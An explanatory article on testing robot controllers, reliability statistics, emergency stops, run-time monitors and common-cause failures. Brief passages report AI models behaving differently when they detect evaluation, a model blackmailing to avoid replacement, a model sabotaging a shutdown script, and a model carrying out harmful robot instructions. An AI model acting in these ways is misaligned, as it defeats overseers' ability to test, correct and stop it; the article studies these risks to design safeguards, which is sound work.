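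Most of the evidence comes from language models. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be from a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

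Recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour. In an Anthropic experiment published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it wrote that it was a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Anthropic's later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. In the 2026 intrusions, by contrast, Anthropic's models mistook real systems for part of an exercise.

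There seems to be no published experiment in which a robot's learned controller recognised a test and behaved more safely because of it. This is limited reassurance, because few researchers appear to have looked. The policies that Choromanski and colleagues tested were built on a model trained on text and images, so some of what language models can do may carry over to robots. A simple walking controller that senses only its own joints has much less information for recognising a test.

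A machine can behave differently in a test without understanding that it is being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but similar behaviour can arise through selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes a researcher who removed simulated organisms if they reproduced too fast in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing there and carry on elsewhere. A developer who keeps retraining a robot until it passes the same test applies similar selection.

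The developer can check whether a simple program can tell the simulator's sensor data from the real robot's. If it can, the controller might be able to as well. The same check can compare data from rehearsals and the show. To make rehearsals more like the show, staff can stand in for visitors, with the same lighting and phones in their hands, and the controller should receive no signal that marks a run as a test.

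### What simulation does well

At 20 minutes each, 3,000 real runs would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of walking day and night. A simulator can do them much faster on several computers at once, and a simulated fall doesn't damage the machine. The developer can also simulate a new foot or a different speed limit before trying it on the real machine, and discard the ideas that fail.

Researchers can also use simulation to test situations that nobody should stage with real people. Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of the robot's table, then ran the policy in the video model. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors lying inside. The researchers then set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

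When a simulated run shows a fault, the developer can check for it on the real machine, so the finding does not depend on the simulator being accurate. A single run can reveal a real fault, and ruling out an artefact of the simulator takes little time. A run that shows no faults cannot be checked this way, so it is evidence about the real machine only to the extent that the simulator has been validated.

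The developer would therefore do better to use most of the simulated runs to look for failures. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests combining lighting, contact properties, delays and worn hardware in ways that would be too costly or dangerous to arrange physically. For the walking robot, a run might combine a slippery patch, a camera flash and a sensor that fails halfway through a step. If the simulated robot falls towards the fence, the developer can repeat the worst few cases in the empty bay, with the robot on a tether and a padded dummy behind the mesh.

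## What a number of passed tests can show

One run without a fault is weak evidence that the machine is reliable, but a long series of them puts an upper limit on its plausible failure rate. That limit depends on the number of runs, how much they differed, and what the developer changed between them.

### The rule of three

Suppose the robot has the same chance *p* of failing in every run, and no run affects another. The chance of a clean run is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the luckier the developer must have been to see no failures. Statisticians often set the limit at the point where that luck would be 1 in 20:

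(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After *n* clean runs, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate at or above this limit would produce such a clean record at most about one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular robot is under the limit.

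The 3,000 failure-free simulated runs put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate in simulation, and the 30 failure-free runs on the real robot put an upper bound of about 10% on its failure rate. The developer can't pool them into 3,030 runs, because the simulated robot may fail at a different rate from the real one.

A limit of 10% is weak, as the chance of getting 30 clean runs from a faulty robot shows:

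| True failure rate | Chance of 30 clean runs in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 1 in 20 | 21% |
| 1 in 10 | 4% |
| 1 in 5 | 0.1% |

The limit also depends on what counts as a failure. In the 30 paired trials with slower arms, the robot failed five times under the stricter score. Suppose that each time it came within half a metre of the fence but did not touch it or fall. The limit would then be 10% for falls and contact, since there were none in the 30 trials, and about 32% for coming too close.

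### How a clean record can mislead

Runs that are nearly identical add little evidence. If a simulator starts every run from the same position with the same settings, 3,000 runs may provide no more evidence than one. Real runs can have the same problem. Suppose the developer did the 30 runs on three days, and the robot's footing depends on how the cleaners left the floor each morning. The runs then tested only three floor conditions. With *n* = 3, the exact formula gives a limit of 63%.

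Test cases must also be statistically representative of actual use, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Suppose visitors wave at the robot in a fifth of shows, but nobody waved in rehearsal. The 30 runs then put an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate in shows without waving, but no limit on the rate in shows with waving. Over all shows, the limit is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100%, or 28%.

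A software change resets the count of passed tests to zero, unless the developer can show that the change does not affect the behaviour in question. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time and see no failure arise from it.

A developer may also adjust something after each failure and restart the count. Even if the adjustments do nothing, a robot that fails one run in ten will eventually complete 30 clean runs in a row, on average by the 226th run. The developer should therefore report every run, including those before the last adjustment.

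### Very low failure rates

The rule of three becomes impractical when the failure rate has to be very low. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the example of an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

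Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is only about 16 days. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and the walking robot's controller may send hundreds of commands a second, so the exception doesn't help much with either.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

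Their calculation gives a rule of thumb. If a system has run for some time without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has an even chance of running that long again before it fails. The robot's 30 runs of 20 minutes add up to ten hours, so it has an even chance of running another ten hours without a failure. On the same assumptions, the chance of a failure in the next 20 minutes is 1 in 31.

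According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### The argument applied to cars

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation. With human drivers, the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer's cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

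Real cars will sometimes fail, and a developer may want to show more than that. The distances then become much longer:

| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

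*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two car-industry studies used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula. It also matters little for the figure of 8.8 billion miles, because a test of that length would include about 96 deaths, enough for the approximation to work.

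Driverless cars have since covered about as many miles as RAND's smallest mileage figure for deaths. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo employees, gives an American death rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles for 2024. At that rate, 250 million miles without a death would be enough.

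But Waymo's record includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. RAND's measure counts deaths regardless of who was at fault. With one death, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.74, and the distance needed rises to about 395 million miles. Clubic also reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

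The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American insurers' research institute IIHS, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo drove most of its miles while carrying passengers, which supports Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion that a company cannot establish a car's death rate by test-driving it before release.

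### Adding other evidence

The rule of three uses only the number of passed tests, but the developer usually also knows something about how the robot works inside. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The developer states how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the tests, then updates those beliefs with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini used this approach themselves and were not optimistic about it. In one of their examples, an engineer wants a system to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure but can test it for only a thousand. The engineer would have to believe almost from the start that the system had that chance. They insisted that such a belief needs a scientific basis, and found that a good record with earlier products rarely provides one.

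Later researchers, including Strigini, developed a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The developer commits to a single prior belief and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the developer has inspected the steel stops in the robot's joints and is 90% sure that they make a certain failure impossible. If the developer is wrong, the failure happens at some unknown rate *p*. After 30 clean runs, the chance of that failure in the next run is:

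0.1 × *p* × (1 − *p*)³⁰ ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)³⁰]

If *p* is high, the failure would probably have appeared in the 30 runs. If it is low, the next run is unlikely to fail. The worst value of *p* is in between, at about 3.3%, which gives a result of 0.13%, or about 1 in 780. With no prior knowledge, the result was 1 in 31.

The improvement depends heavily on the 90%. If the developer can justify only 50%, the result is about 1 in 110. An inspection of steel parts might justify 90% for a failure those parts block. A general feeling that the controller is well trained would not, because it gives no reason to think any particular failure is impossible.

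### Looking for rare failures

A developer can also make rare conditions come up more often and then correct the results for this, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a slippery patch appears in one show out of 50 and a camera flash at a bad moment in one out of 100. If the two are independent, they coincide in one show out of 5,000. If the robot falls in a fifth of those shows, the combination causes a fall in one show out of 25,000.

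With 3,000 ordinary simulated runs, the developer would have only an 11% chance of seeing even one such fall. If the developer instead puts both conditions into 1,000 runs, the robot falls about 200 times. The estimated rate is:

200 ÷ 1,000 × 1 ÷ 5,000 = 1 in 25,000

The 95% margin of error is about 12% of that rate in either direction. Reaching the same precision with ordinary runs would require about 250 falls, which would take more than 6 million runs.

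In real traffic it is harder to know which conditions to add. To find them, Shuo Feng and colleagues, in a 2023 *Nature* paper, trained the simulated cars around a self-driving car to drive normally most of the time and make dangerous moves at critical moments. They then corrected for how rare such moves are on real roads. They also tried the method with a real automated car on test tracks, adding the other traffic by computer. They reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

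That speed-up is large enough to change RAND's calculation, but the result depends on the simulator and the assumed frequencies. If the slippery patch and the flash coincide in one show out of 500, because both happen when the room is crowded, the true rate is ten times the estimate. The robot calculation covers only falls caused by a patch and a flash together. A loose cable was not included and would need separate runs.

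### Instructions, objects and people

A list of tested scenarios works best for a machine with few possible situations, such as a lift. A robot that takes spoken instructions can face far more. Suppose it understands 20 instructions and can handle 50 objects in 30 arrangements, while a visitor does one of ten things. That makes 20 × 50 × 30 × 10, or 300,000 combinations, and each new instruction would add 15,000 more. Testing all 300,000 for one minute each would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months day and night. Repeating the tests under five kinds of lighting would take almost three years.

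Software testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions, such as every object in every arrangement. For this robot, that takes at least 1,500 tests, or 25 hours. The method is good at finding failures that need only two conditions, but it can miss a failure that needs three conditions, such as an instruction to hand something over, scissors in the gripper and a child reaching for them.

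Even small changes to a scene can make unsafe behavior more likely. In the robot-arm trials by Peng and colleagues, unsafe runs at the cluttered table were far more common in the changed scenes than in the familiar ones. The robot had the same task in both cases, so they would have counted as one scenario in a test list that recorded only "take the object from the table".

The list will also leave out things that nobody thought of. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated how often new kinds of event will come up by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. Suppose staff playing visitors do 200 things near the fence during rehearsals, and ten kinds of action happen only once. The chance that the next action is of a new kind is then about 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. If visitors do 40 things during the show, the developer should expect about two that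 never came up in rehearsal. Real visitors are probably more inventive than staff, so the true number may be higher.

### The reliability one showing needs

A 20-minute demonstration needs far less reliability than an airliner or a fleet of cars. How much less depends on how much risk it is reasonable to expose visitors to.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, published general limits for the annual risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For a member of the public, it treats a risk above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable in normal circumstances and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

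HSE meant the limit of 1 in 10,000 for people who bear a risk in the wider interest of society, such as those living near a power station. A developer who wants to impress visitors has less justification for using that limit and should aim closer to 1 in a million. A risk of 1 in a million is about the risk of driving 83 miles at the American death rate that Scanlon and colleagues give.

This example assumes that each visitor attends one show a year, so that show may use the whole annual risk allowance. It also assumes that, without a barrier, one dangerous failure in 100 would kill the nearest visitor. That figure is invented, and it would be higher for a small child. To keep the visitor's annual risk of death within 1 in 10,000 without a barrier, the robot may fail dangerously in at most 1% of shows. For 1 in a million, the limit is 0.01%.

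A rate of 1% per show is about 3% per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability. It is about 30 million times less demanding than one failure in a billion hours. Even so, the 30 clean runs do not establish it, because they only rule out a failure rate above 10%, which allows a risk to the nearest visitor of up to 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini's estimate of a 1 in 31 chance that the next run fails puts that risk at 1 in 3,100, still about three times the upper limit.

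A fence changes the result, provided that no single mistake undermines both the fence and the tests:

| Barrier | Risk to the nearest visitor after 30 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 1 in 10,000 | Clean runs needed for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 30,000 |
| Fence that fails 1 time in 100 | Up to 1 in 100,000 | None | 300 |
| Fence that fails 1 time in 1,000 | Up to 1 in a million | None | 30 |

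At 20 minutes each, 300 runs take 100 hours, which a small team could manage in a few weeks. The 30,000 runs take 10,000 hours, or more than a year of testing day and night. The simulator's limit of 0.1% would bring the risk without a fence down to 1 in 100,000, but only if the real robot failed no more often than the simulated one.

The developer cannot show that a fence fails only once in 1,000 blows by counting blows, since ten without damage limit its failure rate to only about 26%. The developer can instead rely on a margin of strength, because a fence that withstands twice the required 276 J at its weakest point will almost certainly withstand 276 J. Most of the remaining chance of failure then comes from mistakes such as an open gate or a missing bolt, which someone can check for before the show. Littlewood and Strigini explain that reasoning from a margin of strength needs an identifiable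 stress and a system that responds to it smoothly. Software normally has neither, because it fails on particular combinations of events.

HSE's limits cover only deaths, and injuries are far more likely. A developer who did 300 clean runs and then left out the fence would meet the upper limit for deaths, but the robot might still hit someone in one show out of 100. At that rate, the chance of at least one dangerous failure over 100 shows would be 63%.

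## Stopping the machine, and whether the safeguards fail together

The risk estimates for the walking robot assumed that nobody intervenes once something goes wrong. At a real show, an operator stands by with a stop button, and a second computer may stop the robot before the operator notices a problem. Both can lower the risk, but only if stopping leaves the robot safe and the stop still works after something else has failed.

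### The three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a guide from a maker of robot arms, defines them in plain words. Their effect depends on the machine:

| Category | What happens | A bolted arm | A walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | Brakes lock the joints | It falls |
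| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | It slows down, then locks | It halts and sits down, then goes limp |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | It holds its position | It stands and keeps balancing |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 and override every other function, according to a manual from the motor maker JVL that restates the standard. Category 2 does not qualify because it leaves the motor powered, so the motor could start again.

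Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure", or a backup to the main protection. Someone has to see the danger, decide to act and reach the button. If that takes one second, a robot at full speed walks 2 m before it starts to stop, so the button is even less likely to keep it off the fence than the robot's stopping distance alone suggests. The button can still stop the robot from pushing against the fence for the next minute.

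### Machines that need power to be safe

In most industrial arms, springs close the brakes when the power goes off, so a bolted arm stays where it is. Other machines may take time to stop, and Schneider Electric warns users of its drives to keep out while a part is still coasting.

Cutting the power makes the walking robot fall, but it travels less far than it could in a controlled stop. At full speed it covers 1 m before the electronics react and 1.3 m as it falls, for a total of 2.3 m plus any sliding. A controlled stop usually leaves it standing, but if it falls at the end, it covers the 3.3 m calculated for the fence. Cutting the power at once may therefore be safer for visitors behind the fence, although a technician standing beside the robot is safer if it stops and sits down.

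A controlled stop also needs working balance software, and a fault in that software may be why the operator pressed the button. The developer can give the robot three seconds to halt and sit, then cut the power whatever it is doing. A robot that does not respond to the command can walk 6 m in that time, so the fence still has to withstand the impact.

Losing power is worse for a drone than for the walking robot. A 2 kg drone flying at 5 m/s, 10 m above the floor, falls for 1.4 seconds after its motors stop. It lands about 7 m farther on with about 221 J of kinetic energy, more than the walking robot releases when it falls over. A net or a tether would have to catch the drone.

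A chemical process can become more dangerous after the machinery stops. Suppose a reaction releases 1 kilowatt of heat into 10 kg of watery liquid at 70°C. If cutting the power stops the cooling pump, the liquid warms by about 1.4°C a minute and passes 80°C after about seven minutes, or probably sooner, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter. An emergency stop for this process should close the valve that feeds in chemicals and keep the cooling on.

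### Separate safety controllers and their grades

If the stop button sends a message to the robot's main computer, it fails whenever that computer freezes. Machine builders therefore use a safety controller, a separate computer with a short, fixed program. It often has two processors that check each other and cut the power to the motors if they disagree. The button's wire carries a current during normal operation, so a broken wire also stops the machine. A wireless button needs to send a regular signal whose loss stops the machine, because radio shielding could block a stop command.

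The developer can test this separation by freezing the main computer on purpose and pressing the button.

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, grades how reliably such a safety function works. It calls the grades performance levels:

| Grade | Average running time before a dangerous failure |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 100,000 to about 330,000 hours |
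| c | About 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10 million to 100 million hours |

According to JVL, a greater hazard requires more reliable protection. The designer chooses the grade by considering how serious an injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. If a technician seldom enters the bay but could be badly hurt by a kick and could hardly dodge it, the stop function needs to be grade d.

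A fault in a simple stop circuit can stay hidden until someone presses the button. At the weak end of grade c, a circuit left untested for 1,000 hours of use has about a 0.3% chance of having failed. Testing it an hour before the demonstration reduces that chance to 0.0003%. The grade covers only the safety function itself, so an alert operator does not improve it, and it does not establish that a fall is harmless.

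### Starship's delayed destruction

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket with its booster for the first time, from Boca Chica in Texas, with nobody aboard. If a rocket leaves its path, switching off its engines only lets it fall, so many rockets carry explosives to break them up while they are still over an empty area. On Starship, a computer called the Autonomous Flight Safety System decides when to fire them.

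The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), wrote in a letter closing the investigation that the rocket strayed from its expected path and the safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay". The letter does not say how long the delay was, but Fortune (2023) reports that it was nearly a minute, according to SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk.

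SpaceX said that September that all the detonators had fired as expected. If so, the computer correctly sent the destruct command and it reached the explosives, but the explosion did not break up the rocket quickly enough. The company's report listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. SpaceNews reports that SpaceX said it had made the system more reliable.

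The rocket was over the Gulf of Mexico, where distance still protected people. A test that ended when the detonators fired would have missed this fault. The robot's developer should likewise run the robot at full speed on the demonstration floor and measure the time from pressing the button until the robot is still and its power is off. Confirming that a lamp comes on is not enough, because the robot travels another 2 m for every extra second at full speed.

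An automatic response to a lost signal can fail too. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Maryland. Its software should have brought it back to base. According to the Navy's account in FlightGlobal, a software fault made it fly the wrong way, and it entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control through another ground station. IEEE Spectrum reports that regaining control took about 30 minutes. The developer should test the walking robot's response to a lost signal by switching off the radio link in rehearsal while the robot is moving.

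### How a run-time monitor works

To prevent an impact, the stop usually has to begin before a person could react. A run-time monitor is a simple, separate controller that overrides the main one when the machine is about to cross a set limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common design called Simplex. It combines a complex controller that nobody has verified with a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. A typical version repeats these steps many times a second:

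1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the machine's position and speed.
3. It calculates what would happen if the machine obeyed the command for a moment and the backup controller then took over.
4. If the machine would stay within its limits, the switch passes the command on.
5. If not, the switch gives control to the backup controller, which brings the machine to a safe state.

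The learned controller can then be too complicated to verify, as long as the other parts are simple enough to check thoroughly. Some engineers do not verify the backup controller in advance either. Instead, their system stores the most recently calculated safe path and can return to it at any time.

Suppose the robot's monitor reacts in 0.05 seconds and its backup controller brakes at 2 m/s². At a speed of *v*, the robot covers 0.05*v* metres before it starts to brake and *v*²/4 metres while braking. Allowing another 1.3 m for a fall, the monitor has to act while the distance to the fence is still at least:

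0.05*v* + *v*²/4 + 1.3 metres

At 2 m/s, the robot must be at least 2.4 m from the fence. The monitor limits it to 0.8 m/s when it is 1.5 m from the fence and never lets it come closer than 1.3 m. This leaves a central square 3.4 m wide for the robot to use, but it can reach full speed only in the innermost 1.2 m. With the slower stop button, the bay was too small for the robot to walk at full speed anywhere.

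These distances hold only if the backup controller can brake a walking robot without letting it fall sideways or stumble forwards. That controller is much harder to build than one that switches off a bolted-down arm, and it needs its own tests on the real machine.

### The X-62A test aircraft

American engineers have used monitors to let learned controllers fly a fighter jet. In December 2022 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began testing AI controllers on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft.

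The Air Current, an aviation publication, reports that a system from the late 1990s monitors the aircraft against more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force's Test Pilot School, said that things can still look bad at first and then slowly improve. He also said that every AI test flight had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

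The team made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Under an ordinary safety argument based on passed tests, each change could have meant counting passed tests from zero again. But the team had not changed the safety trips, so the trips' long record still applied after the AI software changed.

In September 2023 the AI-flown jet fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart, which leaves a safety pilot little time to notice a mistake. During the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the AI. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting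 With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a speaker in a DARPA video as saying that the AI broke none of the training rules.

These results are encouraging, but the Air Force did not report in its announcement how many times the automatic safety system tripped. A pilot could leave the switch alone because the AI flew well or because the automatic system had already intervened. DARPA also found some differences from simulation on the first flights (DARPA, 2023), although it reported no major problems.

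Accounts differ on where the safety trips are. TWZ describes them as part of the AI controllers, whereas The Air Current describes a separate, older system. The Air Current's account is more convincing because it draws on an interview with Gray. Calspan, a company that works on the aircraft, also refers to its unmodified safety systems. TWZ may have confused the trips with another layer of protection, since Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, built training rules and safety protocols into the software that connected the AI to the jet.

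In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested improved rules for keeping AI controllers within set limits, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, using a live sensor to find the target.

Unlike a laboratory robot, the jet has a trained pilot inside, level flight to return to, and usually plenty of air around it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a two-aircraft test, allows enough space for a safety pilot to recover if the test crosses a boundary. A robot in a 6 m bay has much less room to recover.

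A safety trip takes control away all at once. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual monitor on the same aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, keeps calculating what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, which in these tests was a level 180-degree turn. From that it works out a safety margin, *h*, and mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

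Command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

where λ = e^(−β*h*). The constant β sets how early the monitor steps in. If β is 1, the backup command has a 5% share when *h* is 3, half when *h* is 0.7, and full control when *h* reaches zero.

In September 2024, Guardrails completed 14 test points over five flights, with a pilot deliberately trying to break the limits. In one test, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In another, it capped the pilot's commands at 4 g, or four times the force of gravity. The engineers' simplified model predicted the aircraft would stay within 4 g, but the real aircraft briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because it responded with a delay. A developer should therefore set the monitor's limit some way inside the aircraft's real limit.

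The 14 successes alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%. The mathematical proof adds confidence, but it applies to the aircraft only as far as the model matches the aircraft. Guardrails is also designed to supervise AI controllers, but a person was flying in these tests.

### Harm that depends on meaning

All these monitors work with quantities such as height, speed, force and distance. A robot moves in much the same way whether it hands a visitor a cup of water or a cup of cleaning fluid, so a limit on speed or position allows both.

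*HazardArena* (2026) tests learned robot controllers on pairs of safe and unsafe scenes that require the same movement, so a robot does not get credit for safety when it is merely too clumsy to carry out a dangerous instruction. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), monitors for cars mainly check for collisions and unsafe manoeuvres, and do not assess whether a high-level command will later lead the car into a restricted area.

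AI models may recognise a harmful request and still carry it out through a robot. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, harmful instructions for three household tasks. The robot's control software limited only position and speed. The model never refused in 15 trials, and it completed the harmful action in four. The researchers propose asking the model, before the robot first moves, whether it would carry out the instruction in the scene shown by the robot's cameras.

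This check takes little extra computation because it needs only one more call to the model. But the controller uses the same model, so a danger that the model does not recognise can get past both. The check also runs only before the first movement, so it would miss a child who reaches in halfway through.

*Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026) proposes a separate checker for a robot's commands. The Princeton researchers borrowed the idea from nuclear inspections and named the box after Isaac Asimov, whose stories gave robots laws against harming people. The robot's language model turns the user's request into a series of commands, which travel through a one-way connection to the box. The box checks them against safety rules and can change or drop them before they reach the motors. It never receives the user's request, so a clever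 argument in that request cannot persuade it directly.

When the box cannot determine whether a plan is safe, it can trigger a physical test. In the researchers' example, a user asks a robot to put a metal cube into a shipping container. The cube could be aluminium or uranium, and the robot can use a scale or a Geiger counter to find out. A 5 cm cube weighs about 0.34 kg if it is aluminium and 2.4 kg if it is uranium, so one weighing would distinguish them. The box rejects plans that it finds unsafe or cannot verify.

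The researchers showed the method on Spot, a four-legged robot, but their slides include no success rates. Withholding the request also removes information that can show an unusual action is harmless or an ordinary one is dangerous. Dropping a command is safe only at certain moments. If the box blocks half of a walking robot's next step, the robot may fall, so the box would have to block whole plans before they start and leave balance to another controller.

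For the 20-minute show, the developer can avoid most of this problem by removing the grippers, clearing the bay and taking no spoken instructions from visitors.

### When one cause defeats several safeguards

Suppose the fence and the monitor each fail once in 100 showings. They fail together once in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. The wrong top speed the developer took from a data sheet was an example of a common-cause failure, in which one fault or mistaken assumption defeats several safeguards at once.

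Suppose 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both. The shared cause then occurs in 0.1 × 1/100, or 0.1%, of showings. In another 0.9% of showings each safeguard fails for its own reasons, and those failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.0081%. The total is:

0.1% + 0.0081% = 0.108%, or about 1 in 900

Nearly all of this risk comes from the shared cause, even though it accounts for only a tenth of each safeguard's failures. Other shares give:

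| Failures with a shared cause | Chance that both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |

Adding a third safeguard of the same quality helps very little if it shares the 10% of failures that the first two have in common. The chance that all three fail is then about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million if they were independent. The developer would gain more by removing the shared cause.

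ISO 13849-1 has a checklist for preventing failures with a shared cause in two-channel safety circuits. Designers earn points for separating the channels, using different technologies, and protecting them from things like heat and electrical interference. They need at least 65 points out of 100, and the standard's simplified calculation then assumes that 2% of dangerous failures have a shared cause. That figure is meant for parts of a carefully designed circuit. If one small team chose the fence, the monitor and the stop button from the same data sheet, the share could be much higher.

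In the example, the developer should look for at least four shared causes:

| Shared cause | How it could defeat several safeguards | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| One power supply | The battery voltage dips, and the monitor and the stop receiver both switch off | Give the monitor its own battery, and make loss of power trigger a stop |
| One sensor | A camera misses the mesh, so the controller and the monitor both register open floor | Track the robot with a second kind of sensor outside the bay |
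| One model used for both designs | The simulator overestimates the floor's grip, so the robot learns to walk too fast and the monitor brakes too late | Measure braking on the real floor, and set the monitor's limits from the slowest stop |
| A system that can act on its own safeguards | The controller changes the monitor's settings, or the robot pulls out a cable | Keep the settings on a computer that the robot cannot write to, and put equipment out of its reach |

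The last cause is unusual because the machine's own behaviour can disable the protection against it. This can happen by accident, as when a falling robot knocks over the camera that tracks it or kicks the remote control out of an operator's hands. A capable AI system might also interfere on purpose. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The model could do this because it had access to the script. A robot's controller should have no access to the stop circuit, whether or not anyone expects it to interfere.

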